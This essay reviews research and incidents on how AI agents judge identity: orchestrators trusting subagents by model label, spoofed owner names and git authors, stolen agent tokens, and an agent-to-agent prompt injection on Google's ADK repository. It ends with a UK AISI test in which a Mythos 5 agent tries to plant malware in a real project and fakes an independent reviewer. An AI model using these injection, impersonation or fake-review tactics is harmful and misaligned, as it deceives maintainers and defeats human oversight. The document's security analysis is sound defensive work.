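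In one run, a user asked a Minimax-M3 orchestrator to install an archive of project hooks. Subagent A ran a Minimax model but appeared to be from a different model family, while subagent B ran a GPT model but appeared to be from the orchestrator's own family. The orchestrator gave A a read-only search and let B install the archive. Nobody checked B's work, and the untrusted software stayed on the machine.

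Mao and colleagues attribute such shifts to the label alone, but their comparisons do not isolate its effect. Each combination of display, goal and consultation rule has a fixed pool of subagent models, so comparing true and false labels can also mean comparing different pools. A weaker pool could give more dangerous advice under any label. In one of their examples, the pool with true family labels has one Minimax model and three models from other families, while the pool with false labels has four copies of Minimax-M2.5.

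The rise from 25.9% to 74.6% is especially hard to interpret. A third of the tasks require the orchestrator to consult all four subagents, so it should consult the risky one in at least about a third of cases. The 25.9% figure must therefore exclude some tasks or count only answers that turned out to be dangerous. If it counts only dangerous answers, it depends on the models in the pool as well as on the orchestrator's choices.

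The order of the subagents may also matter. With reversed tiers, the share of tasks in which the orchestrator called the risky subagent first rose from 12.3% to 33.9%. But each display has nine tasks per scenario, so the risky subagent's position cannot be split evenly among the four slots. In most of the runs that Mao and colleagues describe in detail, the orchestrator called subagent A first. If the risky subagent was subagent A more often under false labels, it would get more first calls even from an orchestrator that ignored labels.

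Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged most of the outcomes. It agreed reasonably well with human experts on a sample of 96 runs, but it saw the displayed labels while scoring the orchestrator's decisions, and labels can sway judges too. In one comparison in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), a preference score for Claude's texts fell from 60% to 18.48% when the texts carried Gemini's name. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 scored texts higher when told they were its own, and that GPT-5.5 scored texts lower when told they were someone else's. So some of the apparent effect on orchestrators could be an effect on the judge. The judge could not have affected the order of calls, which the researchers extracted from the logs with code.

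### Labels that move while the models stay put

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They put 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families into groups that had to elect a leader or vote members out. Neither game rewarded an agent for favouring its own family. They kept the models the same and showed the agents true family labels, shuffled labels or none.

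Groups of agents split into factions in all 24 experiments with family labels and in none of the 12 without them. When the labels were shuffled, the factions mostly followed the labels rather than the real families. Arbitrary colour names also produced factions. Where the task required agreement, showing true labels lowered the success rate from 96% to 81% and increased token use by 55% on average.

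Models evidently act on family labels, even meaningless ones. But these agents were voting as equals, and none was granting permission to change files.

Same-family preference may be mostly distrust of outsiders. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested how often 12 open models gave up their own answer for a wrong one that seven peers agreed on. The rate was 13.3% when the peers had no labels, 16.4% when they appeared to be from the model's own family and 6.9% when they appeared to be from another. Only the drop for the other family was statistically significant. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the rate without labels fell to 6.7% and the labels lost most of their influence.

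TrustFork also found signs that orchestrators prefer subagents from their own model family. In its two mixed pools, the subagent that really came from the orchestrator's family got a share of the tasks about 20 percentage points above an even split.

### Contradicted and still in charge

In TrustFork, the orchestrator adopted the risky response or let it govern execution in 72.0% of the cases where another subagent contradicted that response, averaged over the 16 systems. The rate ranged from 48.0% for Minimax-M3 under OpenClaw to 100% for Kimi-K2.6 under OpenCode. This is TrustFork's most widely applicable result, and it does not depend on comparing labels.

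The average covers every kind of display, including hidden identities, so it does not show that names caused the failure. In the run that Mao and colleagues use to illustrate authority persisting after contradiction, the orchestrator saw no names. They list 760 runs with such persistence, only 2.7% of the valid ones.

Acting on a contradicted response did not always lead to harm either. The two Kimi models had the highest rates under OpenCode, 92.0% and 100%, but the lowest scores for harm at the end of the task. Mao and colleagues conclude that a low harm score can hide poor decision-making. These rates may also include some harmless decisions, because an orchestrator can adopt a response without doing everything it recommends. In one run, Kimi-K3 relied mainly on a subagent that recommended cloning a suspicious code repository, but then refused to clone it.

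Consulting more subagents helped only partly. When the orchestrator heard from all four and one recommended a dangerous action, it received a safer response in 84.0% of tasks, but that response decided the outcome in only 25.0%. Hearing from all four, rather than consulting freely, reduced the adoption of unsafe claims from 63.8% to 33.5%, but the share of tasks in which the risk spread fell by only five percentage points, from 28.6%. The extra answers increased both contradiction of the risky response and support for it.

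The timing of a correction made a larger difference. Among tasks where all four subagents answered and some evidence contradicted a response, the risk spread in 13.4% when the orchestrator changed its decision before the first action and in 56.5% when it changed its decision after it. Once a dangerous action was complete, the damage remained in 96.1% of cases.

Corrections also seemed to work better when they came from another model family. The orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 3.3% of those cases, compared with 24.0% when the correction came from its own family. However, the risky subagent had been consulted first in 61.2% of the same-family cases and 23.6% of the others, so the orchestrator may already have been more committed to it. Soffer and colleagues found that outside corrections could backfire. When a model's own group agreed on a wrong answer, adding one correct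 peer from another group raised the rate at which the model followed its group from 16.7% to 21.4%. This effect largely disappeared when the model reasoned step by step.

### Three defences

Mao and colleagues tried three defences, all with Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator:

- **Hiding names.** The harness replaces the subagents' identities with letters and removes model names from their answers.
- **Checking before acting.** The harness blocks each change until the subagent has made a fresh read-only check.
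- **Attesting names.** The harness compares each subagent's provider and model with a trusted list, rejects any mismatch and shows the orchestrator the confirmed identity.

They scored eight kinds of failure in each of the three harnesses, for 24 comparisons with the undefended system. One of the eight, final harm, is scored from 0 to 100, where higher is worse.

| Defence | Scores that improved | Final harm, OpenCode | Final harm, OpenClaw | Final harm, Pi |
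|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hiding names | 20 of 24 | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Checking before acting | 14 of 24 | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |
| Attesting names | 11 of 24 | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |

Hiding model names helped most consistently. Scores for failing to notice the security risk fell by 6.2 to 9.1 points in all three harnesses. But final harm fell only under OpenClaw and rose slightly under the other two, so better judgement did not reliably lead to a safer result.

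Checking before acting improved six of the eight scores under OpenCode and Pi but only two under OpenClaw, probably because OpenClaw returned less evidence to the orchestrator. Across the main experiment, a safer response was visible in 20.0% of tasks under OpenClaw, 51.3% under Pi and 65.6% under OpenCode. Checking also increased the average task time under OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds, compared with 270 seconds when the harness hid names.

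Attestation raised final harm in every harness, by 6.5 points under OpenCode, 2.8 under Pi and 0.2 under OpenClaw. The table gives no margins of error, and a difference of 0.2 could easily be chance. Under Pi, all three defences raised final harm, and attestation improved six of the other seven scores. The evidence that attestation does damage therefore comes mostly from one orchestrator model in one harness. The defence trials also leave out how often orchestrators act on contradicted responses, so they do not show whether any defence lowers that rate from 72.0%.

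### Why a proven name can do harm

Attestation in TrustFork proves which provider and model are behind a subagent, but nothing about the subagent's instructions. An attacker can tamper with those instructions, and the model's name will still be genuine. A subagent with a risky goal can therefore present a true model name as easily as an honest subagent can, so the name does not distinguish between the two.

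In one run, the user asked a GPT-5.6-Luna orchestrator to document an installed skill that contained injected instructions. The orchestrator gave permission to write files to subagent A, which was correctly labelled as GPT-5.6-Sol. Kimi-K3, a read-only reviewer, warned that the injected instructions still worked. The orchestrator passed the warning to A, which left the instructions in place and reported the job complete. Attestation would have confirmed that A was GPT-5.6-Sol, but it would not have revealed that the instructions were still there.

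Proof that a model's name is genuine can make this worse if the orchestrator had previously discounted the name because anybody could have written it. Mao and colleagues explain their result this way, and an experiment by Soffer and colleagues makes the explanation more plausible. Models followed wrong peers 19.6% of the time when those peers were labelled "safety-aligned", compared with 13.3% when they had no label. The experiment did not involve cryptographic proof, but it shows that a credential can make models more likely to follow an answer even when it provides no evidence for that answer.

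A harness can still use attestation to reject substitutes and record which model did what, without showing the result to any model. Del Giudice and colleagues similarly recommend that agents see only what they need to know about one another's abilities, while an orchestrator keeps the providers' names for assigning work and for audits. In TrustFork the orchestrator is a language model that reacts to names, so the names would have to stay in ordinary software.

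### What anonymity removes

Anonymity also counters a different bias, in which agents treat an answer differently depending on whether it is their own. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) studied agents that answer a question, read a peer's answer and then answer again. Standard prompts tell each agent which answer is its own. The researchers model an agent's belief as a number for each possible answer. When the agent reads an answer, it adds a weight to that answer's number.

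For example, suppose an agent starts with 6 points for its own answer and 4 for its peer's. If it adds 1 to its own and 5 to the peer's, the totals are 7 and 9, so it gives the peer's answer 9 times out of 16. If it cannot tell whose answer is whose, it has to add the same amount to each. Adding 3 to each gives 9 and 7, so it keeps its own answer 9 times out of 16.

Choi and colleagues compared how often agents adopted a peer's answer with how often they kept their own. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, removing the identity labels reduced the gap between the two rates from 0.608 to 0.024. The labels pushed agents towards the peer's answer in 18 of 20 model-benchmark combinations. Removing them hardly changed overall accuracy, which fits the researchers' proof that anonymity adds no new evidence about the right answer.

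These labels distinguished an agent from its peer, not one model family from another, and no agent granted permissions. The result supports hiding names to reduce bias, but it does not show that hiding them makes delegation safer.

Hiding a name could also discard useful information. Choi and colleagues tested for this by giving one agent a doctor persona. Anonymity made other agents a third less likely to follow the doctor, and had the same effect for a generic assistant. But the doctor was no more accurate than the assistant, so the test could not show what happens when a real expert loses its label.

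Names sometimes do help a model choose. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which 12 models saw matching content under different source names. The models chose papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was medicine, but only 19% of the time when it was computer vision. That is a sensible use of reputation if the attribution is true, but the researchers warn that attackers could impersonate trusted brands.

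In another of their experiments, the models chose among articles on 3,855 news events. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles they picked. Telling them not to favour any outlet had little effect, and sometimes strengthened the preference. Instructions about what to look for worked better. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 Nano to choose among Amazon sellers, telling it to prioritise price raised how often it picked the cheapest offer from 48.4% to 70%. An orchestrator's developer may therefore reduce the influence of names more by specifying the evidence the model should use to assign a job, and having the harness withhold the names, than by asking the model to ignore them.

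## Display names and author fields taken as identity

Orchestrators in TrustFork gave some weight to a model's name. A person's name can carry more weight, because an agent takes orders from its owner and a code reviewer may trust a famous developer. In both cases below, the person seeking trust could simply type the name.

### An owner's name in a second channel

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of working agents. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, using the OpenClaw harness. It had email, Discord chat, unrestricted command-line access, and files that held its memory and operating instructions, all of which it could edit. An owner set up and administered each agent, but other people could also message it.

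The agent in the eighth case study was Ash, which ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a person named Chris. Anyone who could pass for Chris would have a lot of influence over Ash. In another case study, a researcher pressed Ash to leave the Discord server, and Ash spent over an hour promising to go. When Chris stepped in, Ash immediately agreed to stay.

A researcher kept asking Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. A Discord account keeps the same user ID when its display name changes. Ash noticed that the ID and the name didn't match and refused again.

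The researcher, still using the name "Chris", opened a new private channel with Ash. This time Ash accepted the name. It began preparing to shut down its system, and on the researcher's instructions it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, personality and records of past conversations. The researcher also got Ash to change its name and hand over administrative access.

Ash's caution did not carry over because in the new channel it could not access the earlier conversation or the suspicions it had formed there. It judged mainly by the display name and the tone of the messages. In the first channel, Ash could see one account using two names, which looks suspicious even to someone who doesn't know the real Chris's ID. In the new channel, it saw one name and one ID and apparently had nothing to compare them with.

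Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's system instructions, so that the agent has it in every channel. They consider this only a partial fix, because a Discord ID doesn't help on a platform without stable identifiers. The model would also still have to compare the IDs itself, and Ash could edit its own instructions. It would be safer to store the correct ID where the agent cannot change it and have the harness block shutdowns and deletions unless the requester's ID matches.

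This is a case study, so it doesn't give a success rate. The researchers were looking for failures, and one example is enough to show that a failure is possible. They also describe attempts that did not work, including one where an agent refused to help forge an email.

The impostor here was human, but an agent could have passed the same check. The agents in the study also used Discord, and an agent that controls an account can choose a display name and imitate an owner's tone. Even the user ID identifies only the account, so if Chris had let another agent write from his account, its messages would have had the correct ID.

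### What git records about an author

Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code, stores each change as a commit. A commit has an author field for the person who wrote the change and a committer field for the person who recorded it. In *The Attribution Problem*, kody-w (2026) explains that Git fills in both fields from the name and email address in the user's local settings. Users can enter anything there. The fields have to be flexible because a maintainer often records a change that somebody else wrote.

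GitHub, a site that hosts code, links a commit to a user's profile if the commit's author email matches one on the user's account. A false author field can therefore lead a reader to the profile of a real developer who didn't write the commit.

The author field can mislead without any forgery. The coding agent Claude Code used the git settings of a developer, kody-w, so GitHub credited kody-w with 338 lines that the agent had written. The agent did disclose its part, but in the description of the pull request (a request to merge a change into a project).

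Commit signing adds evidence that the author field lacks. The developer's software signs the commit, including its author field, with a private key, and GitHub gives commits with a valid signature a "Verified" badge. GitHub checks the signature only once, according to The CyberSec Guru's *GitHub’s “Verified” Commit Isn’t Unique*, and the badge stays even if the key's owner later revokes the key. As with a signed agent card, a reviewer also has to know whose key it is. If an agent works on a machine that signs commits automatically, its commits may carry its owner's valid signature.

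Few developers sign their commits. Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues studied 50,328 critical open-source projects on GitHub and found that 95.4% of users had never signed a commit. In 72.1% of the projects, nobody had. A reviewer that rejected all unsigned commits would turn away most honest contributors, so in most projects a missing signature is weak evidence of forgery. It is stronger evidence when the supposed author normally signs.

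A missing signature helped expose an attack in June 2026. Florescu (2026), a software developer, describes how a worm added the same malicious commit to five of his projects within 49 seconds. The commit listed GitHub's own automation bot as its author and was labelled a routine update. Florescu treats the missing signature as proof that the bot did not make the commit, which is slightly too strong because many projects run scripts that make unsigned commits in the bot's name. The bot's name only made the change look ordinary. The worm must also have had permission to write to the projects, since a false author field does not let anyone upload code.

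### A reviewer that trusted famous developers

AI reviewers can read a pull request's title, description and comments as well as its code. Microsoft (2026) warns that some of this material is untrusted text that ends up in the model's prompt. The untrusted text usually comes from whoever wants the change approved.

In an April 2026 demonstration, researchers at Manifold Security put a trusted developer's name and email address in the author field of a malicious change, and an AI code reviewer that used Anthropic's Claude approved it, according to SC Media's *AI code reviewer fooled by spoofed developer identity*. The workflow's instructions were to automatically approve requests from "recognized industry legends".

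Those instructions caused a large part of the failure. They made the author's identity enough reason to approve the code, and a human who followed them literally would have made the same mistake. The rest came from the workflow treating the author field as proof of identity. Requiring a valid signature from the named developer would have stopped this forgery, but under the same instructions the reviewer would still approve harmful code from anyone who had stolen a famous developer's key.

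According to SC Media, Manifold says a human reviewer might question an unusual change, while false credentials can fool an AI model consistently. The demonstration only weakly supports that comparison, since SC Media's description of it mentions neither human reviewers nor repeated trials.

Anthropic's training material describes a safer arrangement, in which Claude's findings do not approve or block a change by themselves and a person responsible for the code still has to approve it. A reviewer set up this way could be wrong about who wrote the change without letting it through.

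In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a code author's reputation would sway models that had no rule about famous developers. They asked eight models whether pieces of code were safe. They attributed the same code either to a principal security engineer who had worked at Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, or to a newly hired junior developer. The C and C++ test set contained 435 vulnerable pieces of code and a harmless counterpart for each.

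When a junior developer was listed as the author, the five open models flagged on average 18 percentage points more of the vulnerable code, but also 19 points more of the harmless code. The attribution did not make them better at distinguishing the two. Most of the open models also missed more vulnerabilities when they saw a senior engineer's title than when they saw no author.

The commercial models reacted much less. The share of vulnerable code they flagged changed by less than 5 percentage points, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the change was small enough to be chance. The author's seniority still had some influence on Claude, which missed 12 vulnerabilities only when the author was senior and 15 others only when the author was junior. In Java code, Claude found more vulnerabilities under the senior engineer's name. These results suggest that the approval rule mattered more in Manifold's demonstration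 than general deference to experts, although Shahriar and colleagues used job descriptions instead of famous names.

A developer can also keep the reviewer from seeing the text that accompanies a change. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, tested two AI review systems on changes that reintroduced 33 known vulnerabilities. Misleading descriptions got 32 of them approved, and removing the pull request's metadata restored detection in every affected case. The experiment concerned descriptions, so it supports hiding author names only indirectly. But hiding names removes less useful information, since a description can explain what a change is for and a name has no bearing on what the code does.

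Ordinary software can also trust a name too much. Anthropic's GitHub tool for running Claude Code was supposed to respond only to accounts with permission to change the project. But it also accepted any account whose name ended in "[bot]", on the assumption that an administrator had installed the bot, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*. Anyone can register a bot, so the ending correctly identified the kind of account but not who controlled it. Anthropic has fixed the flaw.

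### Stolen tokens on Moltbook

An impostor with a stolen credential can use the real account, so it doesn't need to fake a name. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in early 2026, gave each agent a token for posting from its account. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz reports that outsiders could read and change the site's entire database, which held the tokens of all 1.5 million registered agents.

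With a token, an outsider could have posted and sent messages as somebody else's agent. The database also listed each agent's followers and reputation score, so an impostor could have picked the most trusted accounts. 404 Media reported that the flaw would let anyone take control of the agents. Wiz did not report that anyone had done so. In its own test, Wiz only edited existing posts, which did not require an agent's token. Moltbook closed the last hole about three hours after Wiz reported the problem.

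The fixes for the other two cases would not have caught an impostor on Moltbook. The impostor's messages would have come from the real account, so the permanent account ID would have matched.

A single flaw exposed 1.5 million tokens, so stealing each one took almost no effort, and a valid token was no longer good evidence of who was posting. Closing the database prevents further theft, but tokens that have already been copied still work until the site replaces them. Wiz's timeline lists only repairs to the database.

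A token did not show that an AI agent was using the account, even when the token's owner held it. Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, and people could pose as agents when they posted. Wiz's co-founder Ami Luttwak told Fortune (2026) that on the new internet "there is no clear identity".

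## A genuine account put to another's use

An outsider needed a copied token to post from somebody else's account on Moltbook, but a persuasive request might have been enough on the GitHub repository for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a set of tools for building agents. Lisichkin (2026) describes in *I'll Just Call You* how a stranger could get a public-facing agent there to call on a more privileged agent that responded only to trusted collaborators. Lisichkin works for Pillar Security, which sells security products for AI, and reported the weakness to Google in June 2026, two months before publishing it.

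### Two agents and one account

GitHub projects can run workflows, scripts that start automatically after an event such as a new comment. Several of the ADK repository's workflows ran AI agents. One agent sorted pull requests from the public, and could read, label and comment on them. Google's *Class AdkPrTriagingAgent* describes a version for the Java edition of the kit. That agent picks a label, compares the contribution with the project's guidelines and posts one polite comment if something is missing.

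Other workflows ran Gemini-based agents with wider powers. They started when somebody addressed them in a comment. One followed whatever instructions the comment contained, and another reviewed code. Anyone can comment on a public project, so these workflows first checked that the comment came from a trusted account, such as a collaborator's. A collaborator is a user who has been given special access by the project's owners.

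The sorting agent posted as "adk-bot", which, despite its name, was an ordinary user account with collaborator status. The agent used the account through a personal access token, a bearer token that lets software act as a particular user. Anything the agent posted therefore passed the check.

The type of token also mattered. GitHub gives each workflow a built-in token, and a comment posted with that token does not start another workflow, according to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*. The rule is meant to prevent accidental loops, but it would also have stopped these agents from triggering one another through comments. It does not cover personal access tokens, which GitHub offers to developers who want one workflow to start another.

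### The confused deputy

Passing the check required no forgery, because the comment really did come from a collaborator's account. The check tested which account had posted, but not on whose behalf, and the comment's text could come from a stranger's pull request.

Collaborator status is a signal that is hard for a stranger to obtain, because the project's owners have to grant it. But a stranger could get adk-bot, which had that status, to post particular words just by opening a pull request with instructions its model would follow. The status was therefore poor evidence of who wanted the work done, even though it was good evidence of whose account it was.

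Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave the problem its name, and tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write in the directory where the compiler kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to write there.

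Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". Tymshare gave it permission to write statistics, but its permission to write debugging output should have come from the customer, who had no right to change the billing file. The compiler had no way to indicate which permission it was using. Similarly, the sorting agent had collaborator status from Google's team and a request from a stranger, but its comment carried only the team's authority.

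One remedy is to make the compiler reject the names of sensitive files, but then somebody has to update it whenever a new sensitive file appears. A filter on adk-bot's comments would have the same weakness. If it blocked only those addressed to the Gemini agents, it would not have protected the automation that Google added soon afterwards, which responded to a different command.

Hardy's solution is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to change the billing file could not supply a capability for it. Similarly, on the ADK repository, a comment made at a stranger's request would carry only the stranger's permissions, so the privileged workflow would reject it.

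This is harder to do with a language model than with a compiler. The compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging output in separate steps, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. A model might write a given comment because of its developer's instructions or because of a stranger's text. The harness can avoid deciding which by treating everything an agent writes after reading a stranger's text as the stranger's request.

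That rule resembles information flow integrity, the requirement that untrusted input must not influence trusted actions. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally define freedom from confused deputy attacks and relate it to this requirement. The rule can be a serious limitation where agents need to pass on outsiders' requests. It would have done little to limit the ADK project, because the privileged agents were there to serve maintainers.

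### A record of a review that never took place

The Gemini agents had a token for working with issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests. It did not let them change the project's code, but its holder could comment, add labels, edit other people's comments, and submit or dismiss reviews. Lisichkin had at first assumed that it allowed little more than comments and labels.

With those powers, an attacker could have given a malicious change a false history. The attacker could have reworded a maintainer's comment into a request for an automated review, then made it appear that GitHub's automation account had done that review and approved the change. The attacker could also have withdrawn the request for a human reviewer. Every entry would have appeared under a genuine account, so checking the names would not have revealed the fraud.

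Malicious code in the kit could have spread widely. dev.ua's *Google tools detect first-ever attack by one AI agent on another* cites The Register's figure of more than 90 million downloads, although downloads usually far outnumber users.

### What ran on the real repository

Lisichkin tested the attack in a separate project that reproduced the setup, using a personal account in place of adk-bot. Some parts of the attack had also appeared on Google's repository.

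| Step | Google's repository | Test project |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider gets the sorting agent to post chosen text | Yes, by another researcher | Yes |
| The agent's comment starts a privileged agent | Not shown | Yes |
| GitHub's automation account approves a change | Yes, after a collaborator asked for a review | Yes |
| Someone creates a false record of review | Not shown | Yes |

The most important step, from one agent to the other, therefore happened only in the test project. There is still fairly strong evidence that it would have worked on Google's repository, because the workflows were public and the sorting agent had already posted an outsider's text there. But Lisichkin gives no success rate, and the model in the test project ignored the first attempts.

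Pillar Security's earlier report, *My Agentic Trust Issues*, describes a test of a single agent, also run in the researchers' own copy of a Google project's workflows. The researchers made the attack easier by relaxing the agent's instructions, because they wanted to show what an attacker could do after an injection succeeded. In the ADK test, the agent still had instructions to apply the project's contribution guidelines, so its eventual compliance with the injected instructions is better evidence that the injection itself was feasible.

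Pillar calls the ADK case the first practical, real-world exploitation of one agent through another in a live production system. Lisichkin found the weakness in such a system but did not run the full attack there. Some coverage dropped this distinction. *Google touché par une première* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported that researchers had demonstrated the first agent-against-agent attack in real conditions.

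*AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, classifies the case as an incident rather than a hazard on the grounds that the attack paths demonstrated harm. Its text is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view. "Hazard" seems the better label, since Lisichkin does not report anyone using the weakness to harm the project.

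The abstract for Lisichkin's conference poster *I'll just call you* makes a more modest claim, that this was "one of the first documented" agent-to-agent paths towards a potential compromise of software that others depend on. This wording fits the evidence better because researchers had already made agents steer other agents in laboratory tests, and Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) had applied Hardy's problem to AI agents in January. Pillar has a commercial reason to prefer the stronger claim. Its report adds a documented example of the problem in the live workflows of a widely used project.

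### The same gap in newer automation

Over the weekend after Lisichkin's discovery, Google's team added new agents to the repository. One analysed issues and pull requests whenever an outsider opened or updated them. Another wrote a fix for an issue and opened a pull request, but only when a trusted person asked in a comment. The first agent also posted as adk-bot, so an outsider who could influence its comments could get it to make that request. Lisichkin reported this second weakness to Google on 5 June.

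This time the possible damage was greater. The agents' software was supposed to restrict which commands they could run, but Lisichkin found that the restriction did not work. An attacker who opened an issue could have run other code on the machine where an agent worked and read the secrets stored there, including adk-bot's token and a key to Google's cloud services. With the token, the attacker could have posted as adk-bot directly, without having to persuade an agent to do it.

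It is unclear how much further the attacker could have gone, because Lisichkin could not tell from public information whether the token allowed changes to the project's main code. Google later confirmed that the cloud key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for building and running AI models, in a cloud project dedicated to managing GitHub. A video shows an attack that starts with an issue and ends with the token on an outside server, but Lisichkin does not say whether the attack ran on Google's repository or a copy.

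Cloud credentials can be more dangerous when they carry broader rights. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes another attack on Google's Gemini tooling, in which a prompt injection in a public issue led to full editor access to a cloud project.

### Separate identities for agents

By 2 July, Google had removed the workflows affected by the second report, though Lisichkin noted then that adk-bot's token still had broad permissions. Google confirmed on 9 July that it had hardened the repository in response to the first report, and on 21 July that it had fixed the second weakness.

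On 5 June another contributor, DevVaibhav07 (2026), in *security*, proposed checks to ensure that only trusted contributors could trigger certain workflows, and wrote that Google had asked for the fix. These checks would keep strangers' text away from an agent, but an agent that sorts contributions from the public would lose much of its purpose.

Lisichkin recommends giving each agent its own identity with narrow permissions instead of tying it to a user account with broad ones. If the sorting agent had posted from an account without collaborator status, the privileged workflows would have rejected its comments, and it could still have labelled pull requests. This protection works only if the workflows' check doesn't trust the agent's new identity. GitHub also lets developers register an app with its own identity, but comments posted with an app's token can start workflows, as can comments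 posted with a personal access token. If the project then added the app to its list of trusted accounts, the privileged workflows would again accept the agent's comments.

Two weeks after Pillar's report, Google employees Saboo and Dong (2026) recommended separate identities in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, a post that does not mention the case. They propose that each agent sign its changes to a database with its own key, and that the database verify the signature before accepting a change.

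In Saboo and Dong's example, a customer service agent approves a refund of $149 and signs it. If an intruder later changes the amount to $10,000 in the database, the signature no longer matches and an audit finds the change. But if a customer persuades the agent to approve $10,000, the agent signs that amount and the signature is valid. Saboo and Dong therefore add a separate program that blocks refunds above the value of the order, whatever the model decides.

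A signature on adk-bot's comment would also have been valid. To identify whose request the agent was carrying out, the privileged workflow would have needed additional evidence, such as a delegation token that names both the agent and the person it acts for.

### The maintainer who still has to merge

Google paid no reward for the first report, but gave Lisichkin an honourable mention. Its panel accepted that the attack exposed a token that could be used to tamper with pull requests, but pointed out that a maintainer would still have to merge the malicious change, because the repository did not merge automatically after a bot's review. Google's programme does not reward reports in which an attacker must deceive a person before malicious code can get in. When Pillar published its findings, Google had not yet decided on a reward for the second report.

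Google also rated the second weakness less severe because code goes through an internal import and another review before it reaches the company's codebase. Lisichkin agrees that such safeguards kept the weaknesses from compromising the repository.

How much protection a maintainer provides depends on what they examine. A maintainer who reads the code might find the malicious part regardless of the comments around it, but one with many pull requests to handle may rely on a colleague's apparent request and a clean automated review, both of which the attacker could have faked. Nobody tested whether a real maintainer would have merged a change based on such a record, so the case does not show how often human review would have failed.

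Lisichkin recommends required, verified human review and branch protection, a GitHub setting that blocks a merge until the change meets certain conditions. If the project requires approval from a named maintainer's account, neither an edited comment nor a review from the automation account counts. The rule still checks only which account approved the change, so it guarantees a human decision only if no agent can act through a maintainer's account.

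## An agent that invented its own reviewers

In July 2026, a false review from an AI agent reached a real maintainer during a hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models. The agent, which ran Anthropic's Mythos 5, was trying to get malicious code into a stranger's project and opened a second account to vouch for the code. No attacker was directing the agent, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

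### A hacking test with open internet access

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, describes the test. Agents had to find a protected piece of data in a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. AISI ran seven models on two ranges, 122 runs in all. It gave the agents open internet access because a human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

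In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 17 came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate is a poor estimate of how often the model would start doing this by itself, because some agents picked up what others had left behind.

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours, according to Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*, which draws on AISI's technical report. The agent searched the internet for words from the range's fictional setting and found two developers unconnected to the test. It wrongly concluded that a machine inside the range would install their software, so it could get in by adding code to their project. One reason, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, was that a developer's email address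 used a domain that also appeared in the test network's records.

### A second opinion from the same author

The agent opened a GitHub account under an invented identity and submitted a pull request that looked like an ordinary bug fix. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the code contained malware. The agent denied this from its account. Then a second account joined the discussion, posing as a user of the software who had reviewed the change and found it safe.

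The agent controlled both accounts. Willison (2026) describes a diagram from the technical report in which the first account thanks the second for "the independent verification". A summary of the model's reasoning shows that it timed the second account's comment to look like independent feedback.

The agent also wrote to the developers under other false names. Gooding counts five file transfers from invented senders. Two contained malicious files, and three urged the maintainer to accept the change. AISI could not determine whether anyone opened them.

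A reviewer's approval is informative because the reviewer might have objected. Suppose 10 in 100 changes from strangers are malicious, and a competent reviewer approves every harmless change and catches eight of the ten malicious ones. The reviewer then approves 92 changes, of which two are malicious, so approval cuts the risk from 10% to about 2%. If the reviewing account belongs to whoever submitted the change, it approves everything, and the risk stays at 10%. A maintainer who mistakes that account for an independent reviewer underestimates the risk by a factor of more than four.

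Faking this signal may take less effort than earning it. The agent needed only another account and a few comments, while an honest contributor has to find someone willing to read the code.

According to SC Media, Demir told Reuters that he began to doubt his own conclusion after both accounts contradicted him, and that he did not realise he was arguing with an AI agent. He settled the matter by running the code in an isolated environment, which showed what it did regardless of what either account said, and by using Claude to help evaluate it.

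### Messages for other people's agents

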